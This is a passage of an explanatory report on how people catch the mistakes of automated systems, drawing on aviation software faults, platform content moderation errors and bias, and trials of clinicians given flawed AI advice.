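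The crew did less to contain a more recent fault. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from France's accident investigators, the autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to a copy of the US investigation record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The pilots then diverted to Tampa.

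Within a month, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. The problem affected one version of the software in a computer that moves the control surfaces. EASA (2026) says that a software update had introduced the weakness. On 28 November, the agency ordered airlines to replace the software or hardware on affected aircraft. Airbus reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the work by 1 December.

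The JetBlue pilots could tell that the nose had dropped, but they could not have known that thousands of other aircraft had the same weakness. Airbus could find this out because its engineers knew which software each aircraft carried and could investigate how the computer might fail. The solar explanation came from Airbus, and the US investigation record still lists the software's design only as a possible contributing factor.

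### Reports, recordings and observers

Airlines combine three sources to learn about faults before they cause an accident, because each source leaves out something important. Pilots voluntarily report problems and their own mistakes. Analysts examine recorded data from routine flights, often with software that flags unusual events such as very steep descents. On some ordinary flights, a trained observer sits in the cockpit and notes what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it.

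| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | What the crew saw, believed and tried | Anything the crew overlooked, misunderstood or left out |
| Flight data | What the aircraft did, even if nobody reported it | Why the pilots acted as they did |
| Observed flights | Everyday problems that crews solve without reporting them | Very rare faults, and habits that pilots drop when someone is watching |

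The Lion Air aircraft shows why an airline should compare crew reports with recordings. In the days before the crash, the flight recorder registered the same airspeed and altitude fault on three flights, but crews entered it in the maintenance log only twice. Lion Air's manual defined a fault as repetitive after two occurrences in 30 days, while its maintenance contractor's manual required three. Under the contractor's rule, the log had one entry too few for the fault to count as repetitive. The aircraft also stored a fault history, but the contractor did not use it to monitor repetitive faults.

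Recordings have limits too. Investigators had the flight data and the cockpit conversation from the accident flight, but they could not tell why the captain had not mentioned the need for constant trimming. He may not have realised how much he was trimming, may have been too busy to explain, or may have thought it was obvious.

A good reporting system also needs people who can interpret the reports. In the US, representatives of the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA commonly review voluntary reports together, so people with different knowledge read each pilot's description. The Lion Air captain's message, by contrast, first went to one pilot, who saw nothing urgent in it.

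In *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots reported that crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of the normal flights observed. Most of these malfunctions must have been minor, since accidents are very rare, and many had nothing to do with automation. But a study of accidents alone would miss almost all the problems that pilots handled successfully. The working group also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and hesitated to take over.

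### AI and smaller crews

Machine learning could leave pilots overseeing systems that engineers understand less fully than they understand MCAS or the A330's computers. EASA divides AI applications into those that assist a person, those that work in a team with a person and those that act more independently. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two groups, in which a person keeps a substantial role. The agency's first detailed standards for trustworthy AI in aviation, proposed in November 2025, have the same scope.

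Manufacturers have also proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as two pilots at the controls, at least with current cockpits. The study's concerns included fatigue, a pilot falling ill while alone and the loss of the pilots' checks on each other.

The Denpasar flight illustrates the last concern. The captain found the fault by comparing two sets of instruments, then gave control to a colleague whose display was correct. The third pilot noticed the dive while the captain was reaching for a checklist, and later helped monitor the flight and follow the procedures. Qantas flight 72 also carried three pilots, but two flights are too few to prove that the extra pilot changed the outcome. The two pilots on the Lion Air accident flight did not help each other much, because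 one was absorbed in controlling the aircraft and the other in finding and reading a checklist.

### What carries over to machine learning

The most useful lesson for AI is that developers can rely too heavily on overseers. Boeing justified a less reliable design for MCAS by assuming that pilots would catch a fault. The developer of the head-scan tool would make the same mistake if it accepted a higher rate of missed bleeds because a radiologist reads every scan. The radiologist might miss them too, since breast-screening readers found fewer of the missed cancers when they had their tool's help. A fair test of overseers would include the other alerts, interruptions and misleading information that accompany a real failure.

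Hospitals need recordings too. A doctor who reports that a tool "behaved strangely" may leave out the detail that would explain it, just as the Lion Air captain did. If the hospital keeps the scan, the tool's output and the software version, a data scientist can reconstruct the case without depending on the doctor's account.

But pilots have advantages that many overseers of AI lack. They can feel an aircraft dive and compare the instruments on each side of the cockpit. A doctor can similarly check a drug dose against a prescription, but has less to go on when listening to an ambiguous heart sound. If an AI tool misses a bleed, the doctor gets no physical warning and may have no second instrument to check. The Qantas crew's success is therefore weak evidence that doctors or moderators will notice when an AI system fails.

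Engineers have an advantage too when software follows written rules. Once Airbus's engineers knew that errors 1.2 seconds apart could lead the A330's computers to act on bad data, they could rewrite the rule responsible. A machine-learning model may have no single rule to rewrite. Its developers can retrain it with more examples of the failure, but that may change other answers, so they have to test the whole system again.

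A correction also works more predictably across a fleet of similar aircraft. An A320 with the vulnerable software needed the same repair wherever it flew, whereas the sepsis model needed a different alert score at each hospital.

Finally, a single failure is stronger evidence of a problem in aviation than in a hospital. An airliner should almost never dive by itself, so one dive was enough reason to examine the whole A320 fleet. A hospital expects some errors from the head-scan tool, so one more missed bleed does not show that anything has changed.

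## Who catches the mistakes of automated content moderation?

Social media platforms make too many moderation decisions for anyone to investigate each one. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight large platforms sent to a European Union database between July and December 2025, or about 40 decisions a second. Platforms often learn of a mistake only when a user complains, and in several cases they corrected the mistake only after an outside body asked about it.

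### The path of a post

Much of the detailed evidence concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board, an independent body, hears appeals from Meta's users and publishes its reasoning. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations.

Facebook and Instagram can check a post automatically in two ways. A classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a post breaks a rule, such as the ban on nudity. A matching bank is a set of images and videos that human reviewers have already judged. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), software converts each banked item into a string of data called a hash and uses it to find copies in new posts and sometimes old ones. The software can delete a match, cover it with a warning, or leave it alone if reviewers have banked it as harmless. A classifier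 can misjudge an image nobody has seen before. If reviewers misjudge an item in a matching bank, the software repeats their mistake when it finds a match.

Some posts then go to moderators, who work through a queue, often for outside contractors. Specialists in policy or language handle far fewer cases. During a crisis in May 2021, for example, Meta set up an operations centre with regional experts and native speakers of Arabic and Hebrew, according to its *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*. Users can usually appeal the removal of a post, though not every appeal reaches a person. If the appeal fails, they can turn to the Board.

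| Person | What they see | How long they have |
|---|---|---|
| Queue moderator | One post, sometimes with guidance from a matching bank | As long as the queue allows |
| Engineer | Counts of removals, appeals and reversals | Varies, with a 48-hour target in some matching banks |
| Policy or language expert | A few difficult or urgent cases, with more of their context | Longer than a moderator, except in a crisis |
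| Oversight Board member | The post, the user's statement and Meta's answers to questions | Months |

Moderators can suddenly have much less time for each post. Staff told BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's conduct in the May 2021 crisis, that cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days. A team that normally had a minute for each post would have had six seconds on such a day, unless it let the queue grow.

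### One wrong entry in a matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta removed the post because it matched an image in a bank of content linked to criminal organisations. A human reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake.

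Meta's procedure for such banks required two reviewers to agree, so a second person had apparently made the same mistake. A second reviewer guards well against random slips. If each reviewer wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless images and their errors are unrelated, both will flag only one harmless image in 2,500. But two people who don't recognise a satire of the Colombian police can easily misread it in the same way.

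The software then removed copies of the cartoon across the platform. Users appealed against 215 of these removals, and moderators granted 210 of the appeals, or 98 per cent. These moderators did much better than the doctors who adopted an AI tool's wrong advice, probably because comparing a cartoon with a written rule is an easier check. But moderators could override only one removal at a time, and the cartoon stayed in the bank.

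Meta's engineers also had evidence of the mistake. The removals and successful appeals triggered an automatic alert to an engineering team around the time Meta removed the Colombian user's post. A month later, the cartoon was still in the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging the cartoon. An engineer can tell from the counts that an entry needs attention, but someone who knows the rules has to decide whether the image breaks them, as moderators had already done in 210 individual appeals.

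The case reached the Board because Meta rejected the Colombian user's appeal, this time on the ground that the cartoon incited violence. Users can bring a case to the Board only if they still disagree with Meta after its own appeal process, so the people who had won their appeals could not have brought this one. Once the Board selected the case, Meta accepted that the cartoon broke no rule and reversed all the remaining removals.

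Meta later described several improvements in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (last updated in 2023). Alerts about unusual numbers of appeals go to operations teams, who can move an image from its bank to a bank of items to ignore. Some teams have what Meta calls an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops automatic removals after a small number of successful appeals until someone has reviewed the image again. For some established banks, staff remove items with many appeals within 48 hours. These measures provide a way to act on the engineers' alert, which the cartoon case lacked.

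Outsiders still have few ways to check the banks. CDT (2022), a digital rights organisation, told the Board that Meta published so little about the bank in this case that CDT could only infer what kind of database it was. Meta told the Board how many copies of the cartoon it had removed but did not allow the Board to publish the number. Meta also declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that they would mislead readers because a later step in moderation may correct an earlier mistake. That argument is fair for a single post, but in the cartoon case the later step corrected 210 posts and left the cause of the mistakes in place.

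### A picture without its words

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted an image with eight photographs showing symptoms of breast cancer. Five included uncovered female nipples, which Facebook (now Meta) allowed in posts raising awareness of breast cancer. A nudity classifier removed the post anyway. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written on the image in Portuguese.

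A moderator who read Portuguese could have seen the mistake immediately, even without medical training, but no moderator took part in the removal. The user appealed, and it is unclear whether a person looked at that appeal either, since Facebook had reduced its review capacity during the pandemic. The company learned of the error only when the Board took up the case. It restored the post in December, but the user had made it for an awareness campaign in October.

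The notice to the user made the error harder to recognise because it cited Instagram's short guidelines, which did not mention the exception for breast cancer awareness. A user who believed the notice would have had no reason to appeal.

The Board recommended that Facebook regularly check a representative sample of automated removals, so that finding mistakes would not depend on complaints. A random sample would show how often the classifier was wrong overall, but it might contain very few posts about breast cancer. Someone who knew about the awareness campaign could ask for a separate sample of posts that mention it.

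Meta improved its detection of text in images and began using the new method in July 2021. In one 30-day period in 2023, the method sent 2,500 posts to human review that the software would previously have removed, according to the company's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. The figure doesn't show how many of those posts stayed up, but it does show that a single complaint may represent many mistakes of the same kind.

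Similar cases have followed. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) summarises a case about breast self-examination in which the Board returned to its earlier recommendations. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* records that in 2026 Meta restored an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva, again only after the Board brought a user's appeal to its attention.

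### Arabic and Hebrew

Moderators who don't know a language well enough can find an error hard to spot even when they review the post. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to riots, rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Users complained that Meta was suppressing Palestinian posts, and Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to investigate. BSR interviewed staff and people affected by Meta's moderation decisions, examined individual cases and analysed internal data.

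BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and more often failed to remove Hebrew content that broke its rules. BSR found no evidence that Meta's staff had intended to favour either side.

Arabic varies greatly by region, and BSR thought Meta might have sent Palestinian posts to moderators who did not understand the dialect. Engineers train classifiers on moderators' decisions, so the classifiers had probably learned the same misunderstandings. An engineer who tests such a classifier against the moderators' labels will find good agreement, and a moderator who misreads the dialect will see nothing wrong with its decisions, so someone who speaks Palestinian Arabic has to review the posts again to find the errors.

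Hebrew had the opposite problem. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so engineers had no Hebrew classifier errors to count. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. It had no measure, in any language, of how much rule-breaking content it failed to remove.

Anyone with basic knowledge of the region could have recognised one of Meta's moderation mistakes. A contractor's employee was copying terms from a US Treasury list into Meta's list of blocked hashtags. The Treasury list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and the employee blocked #AlAqsa. People were using that hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered days before. Meta began investigating on 11 May, when it received a report of the block, and publicly explained the error the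 next day. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve additions to the blocklist.

Part of the inequality came from the rules themselves. Meta prohibited praise of organisations that the US government had designated as terrorist, even for what they did as governments. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians could not share some kinds of political comment that Israelis could share about their own government. A moderator who removed such a comment was applying the rule correctly, so the removal would pass an accuracy test. A policy specialist could question the rule, but only by looking beyond the error figures.

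BSR called the dialect problems only possible causes and said Meta should investigate them. It also had no data on how often people broke the rules in each language, so it could not tell how much content Meta should have removed. The evidence that Meta wrongly removed posts is stronger, because the reviewers could examine those posts.

Outside groups had noticed much of this earlier. IFEX, a network of free-expression organisations, says that 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, had documented some of the problems for years. A joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022) says that rights groups had long called for an independent review. These groups had examples from the people affected but could not compare enforcement across the two languages, because that required Meta's internal data.

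Repairing the problems also took years. In November 2024, more than two years after BSR's report, Meta began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect, according to Meta (2025). By June 2025 the company had fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations. It decided not to track how much hate speech targets each group, citing limited resources. Without those figures, Meta's staff cannot tell whether antisemitic or anti-Muslim posts are increasing, and outside organisations will have to keep counting them by hand.

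### Bias in the labels

Moderators and classifiers can make the same mistakes within one language too. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines tweets in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans use. Some expressions its speakers consider harmless seem rude to other people. A public tool for rating toxic language scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95 per cent.

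Sap and colleagues examined two large collections of tweets that online workers had labelled for other studies. In one, the workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to label it "offensive". The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and tested it on tweets it had not seen.

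| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the workers' label | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Called a tweet offensive when the workers had not | 46.3% | 9.0% |

An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better on African American English. Its accuracy was high there because the workers had labelled most of those tweets offensive, and the classifier usually did the same. The bias appears in the smaller group of tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, nearly half of which the classifier flagged. If the workers had mislabelled many harmless tweets as offensive, the true rate of wrong decisions would be higher.

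To learn whether the workers had misjudged the dialect, the researchers asked new groups of workers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. A second also saw the likely dialect and was told to consider what it suggested about the writer's race. A third was told more directly to think about the writer's race. The first group said that 42.5 per cent of the tweets in African American English could offend somebody, compared with 33.1 per cent in the second group and 30.1 per cent in the third.

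A little context therefore changed many judgements, but the lower figures aren't necessarily the right ones. About three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have avoided calling tweets offensive for fear of seeming prejudiced. The researchers also used software to guess the dialect, and assumed that tweets in one dialect were on average no more toxic than those in another. Their classifiers were research models, not a platform's own. Still, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found systematic racial bias in all five datasets they examined in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). Davidson and Weber had helped to create one of the datasets that Sap and colleagues used, but hadn't noticed the bias at the time.

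Finding this problem took enough familiarity with the dialect to see that a particular tweet was harmless, and the skill to measure labels over thousands of tweets and show that the mistake was systematic. Like the hospital managers who questioned an AI tool's reported accuracy, the researchers had to stop assuming the labels were correct.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Users know things about their posts that nobody at the platform knows, such as what a joke refers to, whom they were quoting and what a slang word means among their friends. By appealing, they can share some of this knowledge with the platform, or at least signal that somebody should look again. But the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the number of mistakes, because it also depends on how many people appeal.

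Suppose a classifier removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages and is wrong about 1,000 of them in each. In one language, users appeal 20 per cent of the wrongful removals. In the other, where fewer people understand the notice or expect an answer, they appeal 2 per cent. If moderators grant nine out of ten of these appeals, the platform will record 180 mistakes in the first language and 18 in the second, although the classifier is equally bad in both. The share of appeals that succeed will not show that more mistakes go unreported in the second language, since it is 90 per cent in both. But if people who read the languages checked 300 random removals in each, they would find about 30 mistakes in each.

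Low appeal rates also weaken automatic safeguards. If a matching bank wrongly removes 50 copies of an image in the language where 2 per cent of users appeal, the platform can expect one appeal. That is too few to trigger a circuit breaker that requires several successful appeals.

People may not appeal because they believe the notice, don't know that software made the decision, or doubt that anybody will read their explanation. At the time of BSR's review, Meta did not tell users when it had made their posts less prominent, so they could not challenge it. BSR also found that users who had not appealed a wrong removal kept the "strike" on their account, which could limit their reach later, even though the mistake never entered the record of successful appeals.

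Appeals are even worse at revealing harmful posts that a platform has left up, because the person who posted them will not complain and somebody else has to report them. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a user who reported an AI-generated image of an Indian woman as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then automatically closed the user's appeal. No moderator, policy expert or engineer had examined the image when the user took the matter to the Board. Meta then removed the image and disabled the account that had posted it.

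People also appeal against correct removals, and organised groups can flood a platform with reports about posts they dislike. So a platform still needs someone to judge each complaint, and someone else to notice when many complaints have the same cause.

### When people and software disagree

On Reddit, volunteers moderate their own communities with the help of bots. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined about 578,000 cases in which moderators had taken conflicting actions on the same post or comment. At least one bot was involved in 46 per cent of them. In 93 per cent of the sequences where a human acted after a bot, the human restored something the bot had removed.

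The 93 per cent figure covers only disputed decisions on Reddit, so it leaves out the bot removals that moderators accepted. It shows that the bots' disputed decisions were mostly removals, but not how often the bots were wrong or what they missed. More than half the disputes involved no bot. Experienced moderators often corrected less experienced ones, so "human review" can mean quite different things depending on who does it.

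Human moderators can correct only the mistakes they see, and software increasingly decides which posts they see. A common approach is to send them the posts a model is least confident about. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that this can fail because a model's confidence does not necessarily reflect how much people disagree about a post. In its tests on public datasets, models were sometimes more confident about the posts that divided human raters. Posts that can divide raters include satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language. If a model confidently classifies a joke as an insult, this approach will not send the post to a moderator.

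The paper recommends using a signal that has been checked against real disagreement among people to choose which posts to review. But its own measure of disagreement comes from one group of raters, and another community might disagree about different posts.

Meta already uses language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to shorten its queues. In early 2025 the company reported that the models were taking posts out of the queue when highly confident that the posts broke no rule, according to the technology news site TechRound. This gives moderators more time for the remaining posts, but they will never see a threat that the model confidently misclassifies as harmless unless someone reports it or the platform checks a sample of the posts taken out of the queue.

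To make moderation decisions visible to outsiders, the EU's Digital Services Act requires a statement of reasons for each one. The 630 million records that Trujillo and colleagues collected came from this requirement. They give the type of decision and the stated grounds but not the post itself, so an outsider cannot judge whether the decision was right. The Act also forbids large platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

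Platforms' moderation data don't reliably show whether a person was involved. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with the data from all eight platforms, despite new rules meant to make their reports consistent. They also cite earlier studies in which X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their summaries, while the matching records in the EU database described the decisions as not fully automated. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) also cites research showing that platforms omit many optional details that would make the database more useful.

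Some researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured how long the social network Bluesky took to attach warning labels to posts. Labels that appeared on many posts within seconds were probably automatic, while those that took hours or days, such as labels for threats and rudeness, probably involved people. A long delay might also reflect a slow automated process or a post sitting unread in a queue, and it does not show whether the person who reviewed the post had the right knowledge.

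### Fewer people in the queue

Large platforms are replacing many of their moderators with AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that had supplied these contractors.

Language models had already taken over about half of the work that Meta used to send to human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta planned to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May 2026 included people on its integrity teams, which deal with threats such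 as hate speech and coordinated disinformation.

TikTok is making similar cuts. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed workers are contesting the cuts. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs of hundreds of people at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain. The companies also moved some of the work elsewhere, so AI did not replace every job that disappeared.

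Meta has good evidence that the new systems catch things people miss. In its tests, language models made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human moderators on average and found 10 per cent more violations. One system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another prevented the theft of an account by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A moderator who saw only one of these changes would have had little reason to act. Moderators also suffer when they have to look at violent images all day, and Meta intends to give AI more of that repetitive work.

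However, an average can hide a decline for a small group. Suppose human moderators make 100 mistakes on a test, 95 in widely spoken languages and 5 in a small one. An AI system that makes 77 and 10 respectively makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in the small language. A model can also score well by repeating the misunderstandings of the people who labelled the test, as Sap and colleagues' classifier did.

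Some Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's new moderation systems handled nuance badly, particularly outside English, and removed posts that broke no rules. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that the remaining staff worked in "skeleton teams". One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. An employee quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. The impressions of a few insiders are weak evidence about the overall error rate, but better evidence about escalation, since staff would know whether they could still find someone to take a case.

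An outside group's figures also suggest that account removals on Meta's platforms may have risen. Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, recorded 210 removals in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the group can count only the removals it hears about, so the increase may reflect more people learning where to report them. Some of the removals may also have been correct. Meta denies any political bias and points out that users can appeal.

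Under Meta's plan, experts will still design, train and evaluate the systems and make the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. In effect, the company is moving oversight from operators to machine-learning specialists and domain experts. This could work well for problems that appear in the figures, if someone acts on them faster than Meta did in the cartoon case.

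Relying less on human moderators is riskier for mistakes that only a person reading the post would recognise. Meta trained its language models partly on moderators' past decisions in appeals. If far fewer people make such decisions, the company will have fewer fresh examples of what new slang or a new political joke means. Meta says that its systems can adapt quickly to changing expressions, and they already cover many more languages than before. To check whether the systems interpret a new expression correctly, Meta will still need to show posts containing it to people who use it, including posts that nobody has appealed.

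## Can explanations or training let one group do another's work?

An organisation that wants to keep its operators as overseers can try to supply the knowledge they lack, either by showing them an explanation with each output or by training them in AI. Regulators have encouraged explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA has asked developers of medical AI to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

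### Heat maps

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians could use an explanation to catch a biased model. They gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without help and six with a model's advice, and the researchers deliberately used a biased model in three of those six. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people.

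About half the clinicians also saw a heat map that coloured the areas of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, these areas were plainly irrelevant. The pneumonia model had relied on signs of age such as low bone density, and the heart-failure model on body fat. The clinicians got 73 per cent of diagnoses right on their own, and the advice changed that figure as follows:

| | Advice only | Advice with heat map |
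|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a small further loss to a recovery of about 7 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But clinicians who could see that a model had used the bones to diagnose a lung disease still did much worse than they would have done alone.

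The participants almost certainly had the medical knowledge to object, but many probably did not understand what the coloured areas meant. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67 per cent did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so they had little reason to treat a coloured patch on a collarbone as a warning.

Heat maps have also added little in other tests. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI system's prediction and 88.5 per cent when a heat map was added to the prediction. The last gain was not statistically significant. In the radiography study described earlier, Rainey and colleagues found that heat maps tended to make people less sure of their diagnosis. More knowledge of machine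 learning might help, but data scientists also misread charts from tools designed for them.

### Reasons in words

A 2026 trial had a better result with written explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. Some worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind one diagnosis.

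Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 support this only in part:

| Format | GPT-4's first answer was right | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
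|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possibilities | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the text that came with the diagnosis was itself correct.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better partly because they accepted more of the correct advice, and partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step. In cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and the reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy. The reasoning may therefore have a real benefit, but the trial is weak evidence that written reasons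 help doctors catch errors.

The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when its first answer was wrong, even though doctors are used to such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list seems complete, so the reader stops looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it.

Showing people evidence may be more useful than giving them an argument. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ways of helping people check facts in an AI system's output. People relied too much on an assistant that displayed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and other evidence. This fits the experience of doctors who use AI scribes and can check a drug dose against a prescription in seconds. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's leading answers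 made them 17.4 points more accurate on questions the model got right, but brought no significant gain on those it got wrong.

Content moderators often have no time to read explanations. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that working moderators often ignored generic explanations, but that structured ones reduced their decision time by 7.4 per cent. That would let a team handle about 8 per cent more posts, which is useful on an ordinary day but would hardly matter if a crisis multiplied the queue by ten.

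### A 20-hour course

Training might work where explanations fail, if doctors learned beforehand how AI systems go wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial later published in NEJM AI, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

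Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. About 70 per cent of the physicians chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Reviewers who did not know which advice a physician had received then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

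Physicians given accurate advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. This gap probably understates the harm from the errors, because only three of the second group's six cases contained them. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group scored only about 62 per cent on the cases with errors.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electrical test of her muscles. The physicians had received no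 such test, so they could have recognised that something was wrong without knowing much about either disease.

The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to bad advice. But it can't show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group. Untrained physicians' scores might have dropped more with the planted errors, or by the same amount. The untrained clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment can't serve as a comparison, since they had different cases, a different kind of AI and a different scoring method.

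A proper test would include both trained and untrained physicians, and would give accurate advice to half of each group and flawed advice to the other half. Comparing the trained and untrained physicians who received accurate advice would show whether the course had simply made physicians more suspicious of all advice.

Other studies of training also lack an untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 physicians, all of whom were trained. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, a study of a course for general practitioners and internists, had no untrained group either. Its researchers expected few doctors to finish the long tests without the course as a reward.

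Comparing staff who happen to have had training with those who have not can't by itself show that training made the difference. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian hospital. Nurses trained in the rules for AI were more likely to use a warning system as the hospital's procedures required, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other differences between the nurses.

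One experiment did include an uninformed group, though it tested a warning rather than a course. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students pretended to be clinicians and classified tissue samples for signs of an invented disease. The researchers told some that the AI system was right 80 per cent of the time, told others that it was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and told the rest nothing. Warning students about errors made them less likely to adopt the system's bias. This suggests that telling operators a simple fact about a system can be useful, but it is weak evidence of what 20 hours of teaching would add for a practising doctor.

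### Help with the case at hand

Qazi's team has since tested a way to help trained physicians while they work on a case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

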